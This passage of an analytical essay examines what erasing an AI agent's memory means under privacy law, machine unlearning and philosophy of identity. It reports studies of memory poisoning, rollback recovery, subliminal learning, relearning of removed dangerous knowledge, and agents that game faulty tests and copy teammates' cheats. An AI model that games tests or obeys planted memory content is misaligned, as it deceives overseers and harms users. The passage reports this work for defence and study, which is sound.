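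Under these orders, a model must be deleted if the photos were used at all to train it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the photos improved the model, that anyone could recover a face from it, or that training on other photos would have produced a different model. Even a model identical to one trained on lawful data would have to be deleted. In this respect the orders are stricter than the counterfactual standard, and they avoid the puzzle about causes that make no difference.

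A 2023 case against Amazon more closely resembles that of an agent with a memory. The government alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings of their children's conversations with Alexa, the company kept transcripts in some of its databases. A transcript is a simple form of derived memory. Amazon paid $25 million, and the settlement barred it from using voice data covered by deletion requests to create or improve any data product. The ban directly restricts the influence of that data, but only from the time of the order.

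The orders set only a limited precedent. Most are settlements that bind only the parties they name, and each followed an alleged breach of the law. A user who changes their mind about shop A can't obtain one. Deleting a whole model may be a reasonable penalty when a company has taken photos from many customers, but few people would support it as the routine response to one request.

### Whether unlearning counts as compliance

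Computer scientists often present machine unlearning as a way to comply with Article 17. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes lawyers and computer scientists, warns against assuming this. It separates two aims that the term covers: removing the effect of training data from a model, and suppressing content in its outputs.

Removing data doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce something similar. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the model might still draw something like Spiderman by combining other things it had learned. A filter can't anticipate every way people will use an answer, and a person who wants their data out of a training set may not care about outputs at all. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will ever deliver full compliance, but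 think the methods may have limited benefits as part of a company's reasonable efforts.

They also question the common assumption that Article 17 applies to trained models. They think requiring a developer to delete a whole model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of the law, since the model also depends on data from thousands of others. Under that reading, developers would have to retrain whenever someone asked, though they could handle requests in batches.

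The case for a counterfactual reading also starts from the fact that nobody can point to one person's data in the weights. "Erased" therefore needs some other meaning, and a model trained without the data is the obvious benchmark. Garg and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both designed their definitions to capture what a right to be forgotten should guarantee.

The EDPB's opinion offers this reading some support. It mentions retraining as a possible remedy, and it lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer might test against. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The attacker can do this only if the model differs from one trained without that data. A developer that wants to defeat every such attack, including ones not yet invented, therefore needs something close to certified removal.

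Even so, the reading doesn't fit the GDPR well. An operator can comply without matching the reference agent, because an anonymous model satisfies the law even if the data shaped its weights, and the operator may keep invoices and records of requests that the reference agent would lack. Matching the reference agent also doesn't guarantee compliance, because that agent still has the flatmate's message about the user, which the user can ask the operator to erase. Similarly, a retrained model might output someone's home address because the address also appeared on a website that stayed in the training data.

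The counterfactual standard is more useful as evidence. If a developer can show that its model closely matches one trained without someone's data, it has a strong argument that nobody can extract that data from the model, unless the data also appears in other sources.

### The shop example under each law

The table applies both laws to a user who asks the operator to erase what they said about shop A. It assumes that the user has a valid ground under Article 17 and that no exception applies.

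| What the operator does | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the message but keeps the summary | Not enough | Probably not enough: the summary repeats the user's words |
| Deletes the user's words but keeps a trait the model inferred | Not enough | Unsettled |
| Tells the agent not to mention shop A | Not enough | Not enough |
| Keeps the summary and adds an instruction that cancels its effect | Not enough | Not enough |
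| Deletes everything except a sealed backup | Probably enough, if the operator repeats the deletion after a restore | Enough until the operator restores or uses the backup |
| Deletes the whole summary, including the nut allergy | Enough | Enough |
| Keeps the flatmate's message about the user | Not enough, if the request covers it | Enough |
| Filters the outputs of a model trained on the message | Unsettled, but a filter alone doesn't make the model anonymous | Unsettled |
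| Retrains the model without the message | Enough, unless the model can still reveal the preference from other data | Probably enough |

Losing the record of the nut allergy doesn't count against the operator in either column, because the right to erasure concerns data that a company keeps. The user might have a separate complaint under the GDPR, which also requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss.

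Privacy law is least clear about the agent's running state. If the plan to buy from shop B is personal data, the operator has to delete it, and the same reasoning applies to the numbers in the KV cache while the session lasts. Regulators have concentrated on databases, backups and trained models. The operator would be unwise to rely on their lack of attention to the running state, since the plan is the part of the memory most likely to affect the user the next day.

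Whether the GDPR requires a change to the model's weights depends largely on whether anyone could extract a remark that a user made once, among billions of other sentences. If nobody could by reasonable means, the GDPR might not require any change. But the EDPB expects the developer to document why extraction isn't reasonably possible, and a regulator who isn't convinced may find that the developer has failed to show compliance, even if no one has ever extracted the remark.

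## Which standard a safety reset requires

Engineers use "reset" for at least three jobs, and each needs a different standard. The causal standard suits repairing an agent that has read planted or false content. To start an evaluation run with nothing left over from the last one, the agent only has to produce the same outputs as a fresh agent, which is the counterfactual standard applied to outputs. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model calls for the accessibility standard, with a seeker who can train the model further and give it tools.

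### Recovering from planted content

If an agent has read a web page planted by a rival, its operator needs to know whether the page still affects purchases, and a retrieval test can't show that. In Yao and colleagues' provider test, agents kept avoiding a provider after the reason for avoiding it was withdrawn, but they never stated that reason.

Many agent frameworks let an operator reject a course of action and return to an earlier point in the session. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when the software removes the rejected part from the transcript but keeps the KV cache. The agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient, and the rejected part named a different one. After the removal, the model's input text did not contain the wrong name in any of the 63 cases, but the agent still sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25.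 When the software rebuilt the cache from the cleaned transcript, the agent never did this. The results varied by model: two of the seven failed in all nine of their cases, and three never failed. The fault occurs only when the software keeps a session's cache after the rejection. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request don't have it.

Removing the source of contamination is sometimes enough. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the one planted item from the memories an agent had retrieved brought the measure of corrupted behaviour below 3% at every difficulty level. But the testers knew which item to remove, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can bring the contamination back after an apparent clean-up.

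### Influence that leaves no trace in the text

Some influence doesn't show in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported one example, *subliminal learning*, in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines it. A language model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A developer then trains a second model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes answers "cat". According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect occurs as long as both models share a base model.

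The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's opening instructions. One model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the instructions used in training, but in 19.9% with different ones. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained, but can be strong with LoRA or explicit penalties that constrain training.

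Skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive models and found that they mostly faded or held steady.

All of this involves training, so it matters to an agent's operator only if a developer trains a model on the agent's outputs. If the agent was compromised when it produced them, the developer might not be able to tell which ones to leave out by reading them, and would need to know which agent produced each output and when.

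Agents can also influence each other while their weights stay fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were instructed not to write code to suit the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so a search for copied lines would have found nothing.

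Marking a cheat as wrong gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

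### Rollback and targeted removal

Once an operator knows that planted content has influenced an agent, they can roll the agent back to an earlier state or trace the content's lineage to find and remove what came from it. Ding and colleagues found no rollback mechanism in the works they coded from before 2025, and none of the works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Several papers from the summer of 2026 begin to provide such figures.

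In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted harmful content in 310 scenarios. In one example, a PDF tells the agent to pay a supplier through a temporary account until June 30. The agent stores the account but not the date, and in July it pays the obsolete account. The researchers tested 24 combinations of model, agent software and memory store, asking each poisoned agent to clean up its own memory. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the legitimate memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. With one memory store, A-MEM, the rate for doing both ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the model and agent software, so an operator would need to test the exact combination they use.

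Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven recovery procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. The score was

harmonic mean (planted entries removed, usefulness kept) × resistance to the entries coming back.

Doing nothing removes no entries, and wiping the store keeps nothing useful, so both score zero. The best procedure deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. Scanning for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted entries looked like ordinary facts. When an instruction was embedded in a legitimate memory from a trusted source, no automatic procedure could remove it and spare the rest of the store. The daily summary that mentions both shop A and the nut allergy is a similar case. Munirathinam's software sets such entries aside for a person to review. These results come from a small benchmark that Munirathinam also designed.

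Rollback avoids this problem because nobody has to separate good memories from bad. In *ElephantAgent* (2026), an AI auditor read a verified history of the session and identified the step where planted content had arrived, and the software restored the last checkpoint before it. All ten trials succeeded, with a median recovery time of 1.8 seconds. Rollback discarded little in these trials because the content arrived at step 3 and the software returned to step 2. If an assistant read the rival's page in March and the operator noticed in October, rollback would erase seven months of the user's memories.

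Rollback fails if the operator misdates the attack and restores a state that already contains the planted content, while targeted removal fails if the lineage has gaps. Rollback seems better when the attack is recent, the logs are poor or the agent could do serious harm. The operator can then replay the clean inputs to recover some of what was lost. Targeted removal is usually worth trying first when the attack is old and the logs are good.

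Both methods can meet the narrower reading of the causal standard, which covers only what the agent wrote while it could see the record. Under the wider reading, the seven lost months also count as an effect of the planted page. An operator dealing with an attack can reasonably prioritize the narrower reading and accept the loss.

### Past actions and the incident record

Neither method undoes what the agent has already done. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing part of a conversation from the prompt does not reverse a file write or a request sent to an outside service. Restoring an agent can add to the damage. In *ACRFence* (2026), software restored agents to a point just before an irreversible action, and they repeated the action in all ten trials. None of the ten agents in the comparison group did. A shopping assistant restored this way could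 order a second kettle. *ACRFence* proposes that software should block such repeats and keep used credentials from working again after a restore.

For a safety reset, the software has to keep a record of what the agent did beforehand. The operator also needs an incident record of what the planted content was, when it arrived and what it influenced. With that record, the operator can recognise the content if it turns up again, resume the search if another affected memory is found, and tell anyone the agent harmed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that operators who claim recovery say which derived items they repaired and tested, and what remains uncertain.

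A strict counterfactual standard doesn't suit the whole system because it would forbid an incident record or a log of deletion requests. The operator can keep both where the agent can't read them and apply the standard to the agent alone. In Vaid's experiments, many agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, which is another reason to keep the incident record from the agent. The checkout software can hold the list of past orders and refuse a duplicate without telling the agent about the attack.

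Erasing data can still conflict with keeping incident records if the planted text contains someone's personal details. Munirathinam's software hides deleted entries by default, which preserves the audit trail, and offers permanent deletion for GDPR requests. An operator might meet both needs by deleting the text but keeping its source, the date and the list of repairs, provided these don't identify the person.

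### A clean start between evaluation runs

Testers run an agent many times to estimate how often it succeeds or misbehaves. They usually want each run to be independent of the others. If every run succeeds with probability p, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the observed success rate over n runs is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 100 runs and a correlation of only 0.05 between them, the variance of the average is 5.95 times what it would be if the runs were independent, so the 100 runs give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Leftovers from earlier runs can also push the average up or down, and more runs won't correct that.

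The counterfactual standard is easiest to apply to a safety reset because the tester can start a fresh agent as the reference and compare the reset agent with it. Comparing outputs is enough, since the score depends only on them, and an old log on the disk does no harm if it can't affect the next run. Outputs include files and any other changes to the test environment, which the tester should also restore to its original state.

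Munirathinam found a failure of this kind while testing memory software. The questions in a test shared one database, and the software picked the closest entries before discarding those from other questions. Old entries filled the list, so searches often came back empty. With a separate database for each question, the score rose from 0.286 to 0.417 on one benchmark and from 0.018 to 0.150 on another, though these trials had only 12 and 10 questions. The agent could never read the old entries, so a retrieval test would not have detected the problem.

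*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured what carries over when nobody resets an agent. Agents did the same tasks in fresh sessions and in sequences of up to 40 tasks. DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate was 5.9 percentage points lower on average in the long sessions, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their usual rates. All three models produced 20–60% less output than in fresh sessions and reused their own scripts, including the mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then used it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything.

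Comparing averages can miss such changes. GPT-5.4's average on coding tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. For example, an agent that always solves one of two tasks and never the other averages 50% and solves half the tasks in all three attempts. An agent that solves each task half the time has the same average, but only a 12.5% chance of solving a given task in all three attempts.

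Notes also carry over some influence. In Vaid's study, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen the accepted cheat and 32% of the time if the first agent had seen the empty record.

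Some testers want to study carry-over, since people use agents in long sessions. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs each agent with and without access to what it has retained, keeping the model, tools and instructions the same. A tester can use a similar comparison to check a reset. If the reset worked, the two sets of results should not differ by more than chance.

### Unlearning and untraining

A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, usually starts with a set of example texts. Exact and certified removal are both defined by comparing the model with one retrained without those texts. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong comparison. The paper uses *untraining* to mean removing the effect of particular examples, and *unlearning* to mean removing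 the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. The names follow a distinction in statistics between training, which reduces a model's errors on the examples it has, and learning, which reduces its errors on new examples of the same kind.

Let D be the training data, S the examples the developer wants forgotten, and S_full all the examples in D of the same behaviour. With A as the training procedure, the two goals are

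untraining: match A(D without S);

unlearning: match A(D without S_full).

In both cases the developer supplies only S, so an unlearning method has to generalise from S to examples that nobody has pointed out.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes. The developer tries to make it forget two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it learned from the many other circles in the data, but it no longer recognises the star, because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it fails on every circle and every star.

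How much untraining changes depends partly on how far the model has memorised an example. The memorisation score of an example is

P(correct on it, if trained with it) − P(correct on it, if trained without it).

A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" has a high score, since no model would give that answer without having trained on that example. But if a hundred textbooks explain the same laboratory technique, the score for any one of them is probably close to zero. A related measure, cross-influence, is an example's effect on the model's answers to other examples. If both are low, the developer can correctly untrain the example by leaving the model unchanged, even though the model retains the technique from the other textbooks.

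Confusing the two goals has led to failures. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work from 2024 on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the developer had found only some of the corrupted examples. An operator who has found three of a rival's ten planted pages has a similar problem. The confusion also affects testing. If a membership inference attack finds no sign that the developer trained the model on S, that is good evidence of untraining, but the model may still have the dangerous knowledge it learned from other texts.

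One objection is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that removing a set of data can change nothing, affect only those examples or remove a whole concept, and that the existing terms don't make clear whether they refer to the input or the result. Another objection is that each paper could state its own goal. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that coordinating terms across a large field is hard but think it would make results easier to compare. Their proposal conflicts with one from Yoon and colleagues, who would reserve "unlearning" for much of what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Until researchers agree on the terms, readers have to check which data the reference model would not have been trained on.

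In practice, it may be impossible to list everything in S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model may learn from many kinds of data. A dangerous skill that depends mostly on ordinary chemistry might be just as hard to define by its training examples.

### Restoring removed knowledge

Even if a reset model matches one that never saw any example of the dangerous material, the knowledge may still be within reach, because a determined person may be able to teach it to the model or supply it in the prompt.

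In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out texts related to biological threats and then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, more than ten times as long as models that developers had adjusted after training. Models trained on the filtered data could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

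Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute what the first result shows in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They prove that a model with no information from the harmful data can still relearn quickly, and they construct an example that relearns in one step. In tests on O'Brien and colleagues' models, they found conditions under which the filtered model lost its advantage, although its answers before the extra training were the same. Those tests used three repeats and a fixed 293 training steps, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps.

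Methods that adjust a finished model have a worse record. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none prevented relearning. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, found no method that both resisted recovery and left nearby skills intact.

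*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how a model can seem to have lost knowledge until it is trained further. On a biosecurity test with four choices per question, a model treated with the standard method NPO got 26% right, about what guessing would give. After three passes of further training, it got 51%. When the testers used 60 examples for the further training, it got 63%, while a model treated with both NPO and a newer defence got 36%.

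Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing, before release, whether further training could restore dangerous abilities.

An agent may recover removed knowledge without further training. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), agents recovered forgotten facts about public figures through web search and forgotten book content from local files. A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from an agent's weights therefore has to restrict its tools and memory store as well. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats removal from the weights as one of several layers of defence.

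Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot control who trains it or which tools it uses. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

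## Which standard claims about an agent's identity require

After an operator deletes part of an assistant's memory, people may claim that it is still the same agent, that it has forgotten what the user said, or that it is as if it had never known. It can be the same agent without meeting any of the three standards. Whether it has forgotten usually depends on the accessibility standard, although psychologists and philosophers disagree about what forgetting is. Only an agent that meets the counterfactual standard is as if it had never known, and even that agent once received the message.

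The main theories behind these claims are about people, but applying them to an agent doesn't require deciding whether it is conscious. For an agent, "remembering" can mean holding a record and using it.

### What the word "agent" refers to

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model's "I" refers to from which changes that thing survives. If the agent is the model's weights, deleting a message from the memory store doesn't change it. *Against Coercion* (2026) lists the hardware, the weights and the conversation as things a digital mind might belong to. None of these quite fits an assistant that someone has worked with for a year, because that assistant also includes the memory store that connects its conversations.

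Hardware is the least useful basis for identifying an agent over time. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, points out that a single conversation may run on a changing set of processors in data centers on several continents. It concludes that identifying an agent over time has more in common with psychological theories of personal identity than with physical ones. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) similarly argues that a character played by a model keeps its psychological continuity if an operator replaces the model with a functional duplicate. That continuity would fail only if the replacement couldn't portray the character faithfully.

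*Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) suggests a behavioral test. An observer should in theory be able to recognize an agent by what it does, within and across sessions, and the agent's identity should survive small disturbances. An assistant that has lost one preference about shops would easily pass the test.

### Whether it is the same agent

In *Of Identity and Diversity* (1694), John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. He held that a person's identity extends back as far as their consciousness of past actions and thoughts. Taken strictly, this means an assistant that has lost Monday's message is not the one that received it.

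Locke accepted this consequence for people. He wrote that someone who loses the memories of part of their life "beyond a possibility of retrieving them" is still the same man, but not the same person who lived that part. This resembles the accessibility standard with the strongest possible seeker. Identity survives if Monday's message is in an archive that the assistant might one day search again, but not if the operator has destroyed the only key.

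Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), showed that Locke's view leads to a contradiction. A boy is beaten for robbing an orchard, later captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and ends his career as a general. The officer remembers the beating, so on Locke's view he is the boy. The general remembers capturing the flag, so he is the officer, and therefore also the boy. But the general has completely forgotten the beating, so on Locke's view he is not the boy.

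An assistant can easily end up in the general's position. On Tuesday it remembers Monday's message. On Wednesday the operator deletes that message but keeps the record of Tuesday's conversation about music. Wednesday's assistant is then the same as Tuesday's, and Tuesday's is the same as Monday's, but Wednesday's is not the same as Monday's.

Reid also accused Locke of confusing identity with the evidence for it. My memory of doing something is good evidence that I did it, but it doesn't make me the person who did it. Likewise, deleting Monday's message removes evidence that this assistant received it without changing the fact that it did.

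Joseph Butler had also objected that memory can't explain personal identity because people can remember only their own experiences, so memory already presupposes identity. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, answered with the idea of *quasi-memory*. A person quasi-remembers an event if their present knowledge of it matches somebody's experience of it at the time and comes from that experience through the right kind of causal chain. The definition doesn't require the experience to be the person's own, so it doesn't presuppose identity. Shoemaker then argued that mental states linked by such chains belong to the same person if no chain has branched.

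Shoemaker had to imagine branching, with people splitting like amoebas, but an operator can branch an agent in seconds by copying its memory store. Both branches then quasi-remember Monday's conversation. Shoemaker also imagined memories stored in the blood, so that a transfusion passes on a few of the donor's memories. The recipient remains the same person as long as their own memories outnumber the donor's. An assistant that imports some notes from another assistant is in much the same position.

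### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave a version of Locke's theory that avoids Reid's contradiction. He counted *direct connections* of several kinds: a memory of an experience, an intention that someone later carries out, and a belief, desire or character trait that persists. From these he defined

- *connectedness*: the holding of particular direct connections, which can be many or few;
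- *strong connectedness*: enough direct connections, meaning at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person;
- *continuity*: overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

On the psychological criterion of identity, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the earlier person. The general is therefore the same person as the boy, because a chain of day-to-day psychological connections links them, even though few direct connections remain.

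Parfit thought he would clearly survive losing a few memories. He also thought that other psychological connections might be enough for someone to survive complete amnesia. He said he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him an obnoxious character. For an assistant, the closest equivalent to that surgery would be new weights or instructions that changed how it treated people.

So an assistant can be the same agent whether its operator keeps Monday's message, deletes it, or deletes it along with everything derived from it. The same is true under a physical theory of identity, since deleting a message leaves the hardware and weights in place.

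Deletion need not be the wrong kind of cause, even on the narrowest version of the criterion. On that version, a radical and unwanted change of character breaks continuity if it comes from direct tampering with the brain. An operator who edits a memory store is tampering quite directly, but losing one message isn't radical, and operator edits are a normal part of how these agents run. Parfit preferred versions that accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all.

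The last condition, that there is no rival, matters when an operator rebuilds an agent and keeps the old one running for comparison. Both may then be continuous with the earlier agent, in which case neither is identical to it. Parfit concluded that continuity and connectedness are what matter in such cases, not identity. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* turns this into an experiment to test whether a model that identifies with something copyable treats the survival of a copy elsewhere as enough.

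A user may disagree with all of these theories about whether an agent is still the same one. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) distinguishes what a system preserves, what evidence of this the user sees, and what the user concludes. An assistant might keep nearly all its memories and still seem like a stranger because it has lost the one joke the user shared with it. The user's reaction is a reason to delete carefully, but it doesn't show that the operator has replaced the agent.

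### How many connections a deletion breaks

The measurements in the section on lineage show roughly how much connectedness an agent could lose. In the smaller run by Ameur and colleagues, forgetting one message removed an average of 58 of 967 derived memories (6%), while forgetting 1% of messages removed 75%. If each derived memory counts as one connection, the agent keeps far more than half its connections after the first deletion and far fewer than half after the second.

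The result depends on what counts, however. The store could also keep the 2,795 original messages:

| What counts as a connection | Left after forgetting one message | Left after forgetting 1% of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Derived memories only | 909 of 967 (94%) | 244 of 967 (25%) |
| Derived memories and original messages | 3,703 of 3,762 (98%) | 3,011 of 3,762 (80%) |

An agent that keeps the original messages stays above half in both cases. Neither row includes the habits and skills in the weights, which the deletion doesn't change.

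The average also hides a lot of variation. The run covered five conversations, so an assistant that had taken part in only one would have written about 193 derived memories, and losing 58 would erase 30% of them. The most influential message had 234 descendants, more than an average conversation produced, so forgetting one message could erase most of what an assistant had written.

The speed of the loss matters too. Suppose an operator removes 6% of an agent's remaining memories each day. After 22 days,

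0.94²² ≈ 0.26

of the original memories are left, about as many as after forgetting 1% of the messages at once. But each day's agent keeps 94% of the previous day's memories. If half is enough, the chain never breaks, and the agent is continuous with the one that existed three weeks earlier. When the same loss happens in one step, the chain breaks.

The comparison with Parfit is only suggestive. His threshold is half of what nearly everyone has from day to day, not half of what a particular person had yesterday, and nobody has established a normal number for agents. He also wrote that no precise definition of "enough" would be plausible. Finally, the sound rule removes every memory the agent wrote with the record in view, even those the record didn't affect, and the operator can have the agent write many of them again. The figures do show that an operator who removes derived memories should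 check how many there are before promising a user that the assistant will be much the same.

### Whether the agent has forgotten

The survey *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (2024) notes that theories treat forgetting as either permanent loss or temporary inaccessibility. *Human-inspired Perspectives* (2024), a survey of long-term memory in AI, traces the second view to a 1969 proposal that people often forget because they fail to retrieve information that is still in long-term storage.

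On a *retrieval account*, an assistant has forgotten Monday's message once it can no longer retrieve it, even if the message is still in an archive. This is the accessibility standard, with the agent as the one seeking the message. On a *trace account*, the assistant hasn't forgotten the message until the stored trace is gone. Tulving and Pearlstone drew the same distinction between accessible and available memories.

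The best-known trace account is the causal theory of memory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published in 1966. Langland-Hassan explains in *Propping up the Causal Theory* that, on this theory, someone remembers an event only if a memory trace connects their experience of the event to their later recollection. In one of Martin and Deutscher's examples, which Shoemaker repeats, I tell you about something that happened to me and then forget it completely. Later you tell me about it. My knowledge now comes from my original experience, by way of you, but I don't remember the event.

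The same can happen to an assistant. Suppose it told the flatmate on Tuesday that the user avoids shop A. The operator then deletes Monday's message and everything derived from it in the memory store, and on Friday the flatmate mentions the preference to the assistant. The assistant knows the preference again without remembering Monday's message. It has forgotten the message on both accounts, but it fails the causal standard because the message still affects its purchases through the flatmate.

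A leftover plan to buy from shop B raises a similar problem, because it came from Monday's message but doesn't record that anyone said anything. People also keep avoiding a restaurant long after they have forgotten why. So an agent can forget a message and still fail the causal standard, and an operator who says only that the agent "has forgotten" hasn't ruled out that the message still influences it.

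The causal theory doesn't require the trace to be in a brain. Sutton and Windhorst's *Extended and constructive remembering* discusses imagined people who can remember only while they carry metal boxes given to them at birth. An agent's memory store plays the same role as these boxes. A backup that the agent never reads is harder to classify, because its trace plays no part in anything the agent recalls.

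The main empirical objection to the theory is that one trace can combine many experiences, so it may not connect a memory to any single event. Sutton and Windhorst add that people partly construct their memories, which makes it hard to decide how accurate a representation must be to count as remembering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on memory, research on this construction has intensified the debate about the theory.

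Agents' memories have both features. A weekly profile can merge what the user and the flatmate said into the line "avoids shop A", and the model chooses the wording. But an operator with complete lineage records can at least list the messages that were in context when the agent wrote the line. Nobody can do that for a human memory, and model weights are more like the brain in this respect.

The retrieval account seems good enough for ordinary use, because people say they have forgotten a name even when they remember it an hour later. But an operator answering a deletion request should use the trace account, because a user told that the assistant has forgotten something won't expect it to come back.

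A test for forgetting should also separate a fact from how the agent came to know it. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence that something is true from its support for claiming that it personally knew or experienced it. After the flatmate's remark on Friday, the assistant can correctly say that the user avoids shop A. If it adds "You told me on Monday", either a trace has survived or the assistant has guessed correctly.

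### Whether it is as if the agent had never known

The claim that an assistant is as if it had never known about shop A is about the whole agent, so the assistant has to match the reference agent in more than its purchases. Even an assistant that matches perfectly has a different history. Donald Davidson gave the standard example of such a difference in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into his exact physical replica, Swampman. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognize the friends, having never met them, and can't remember Davidson's house. He doubted that Swampman's words meant anything until it had lived long enough to acquire a suitable causal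 history.

Not everyone would accept this. Davidson quotes Hilary Putnam as saying it would be absurd to think that the psychological states of two people in relevantly similar physical states were "one bit different", though Davidson wasn't sure they really disagreed. Parfit's widest criterion allows any cause, so Swampman could count as a continuation of Davidson.

A rebuilt assistant is roughly the reverse of Swampman, who has Davidson's state without his past. The assistant has a past that its state no longer shows, so an operator can truthfully say that it is as if the assistant had never known the erased information, but not that it never knew it.

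If the user asks, "Did I ever tell you to avoid a shop?", the reference agent and the rebuilt assistant both say no, but only the reference agent's answer is true. An operator could avoid this by instructing every assistant from the start to mention that earlier messages may have been deleted. The reference agent would have the same instruction, so the two would still match, and neither would deny something that happened.

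### False memories after replay

Replay can give the rebuilt agent memories of conversations that never took place. In the kettle example, the user's "Yes, order it" approved a purchase from shop B. If the assistant proposes shop A during replay, it still receives the same recorded reply, so the rebuilt assistant remembers an approval that the user did not give and probably would not have given.

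The argument against replay runs as follows:

1. An agent genuinely remembers an exchange only if the exchange took place and the memory came from it in a suitable way.
2. Replay keeps the user's side of later exchanges and regenerates the parts of the agent's side that depended on the record.
3. If the new proposal differs from the old one, the rebuilt agent's memory combines that proposal with a reply to something else.
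4. That exchange never took place, and the memory of the real one is gone.
5. Deleting only Monday's message would have left the memory of Tuesday's exchange intact.

So the strictest form of erasure can destroy more genuine memories than the loosest, and it puts false ones in their place.

Shoemaker described how such a memory could arise. Someone might quasi-remember a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the middle and then to the bottom, when two people had each watched a different stone on a different hill. Each half would be accurate, but no stone would have rolled all the way down. In the replayed exchange, the model wrote the proposal and the user wrote the reply, but the user wasn't replying to that proposal.

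A weaker objection than the one about false exchanges applies even when the new turn matches the old one word for word. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. A companion shouts something just before the fall and later tells him what it was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. His apparent memory is accurate, but it comes from the companion's account, so it isn't a real memory. One could say the same of an assistant whose memories come from a replayed log. But agents normally remember by rereading logs, and an accurate log is a reliable cause, so this objection has little force.

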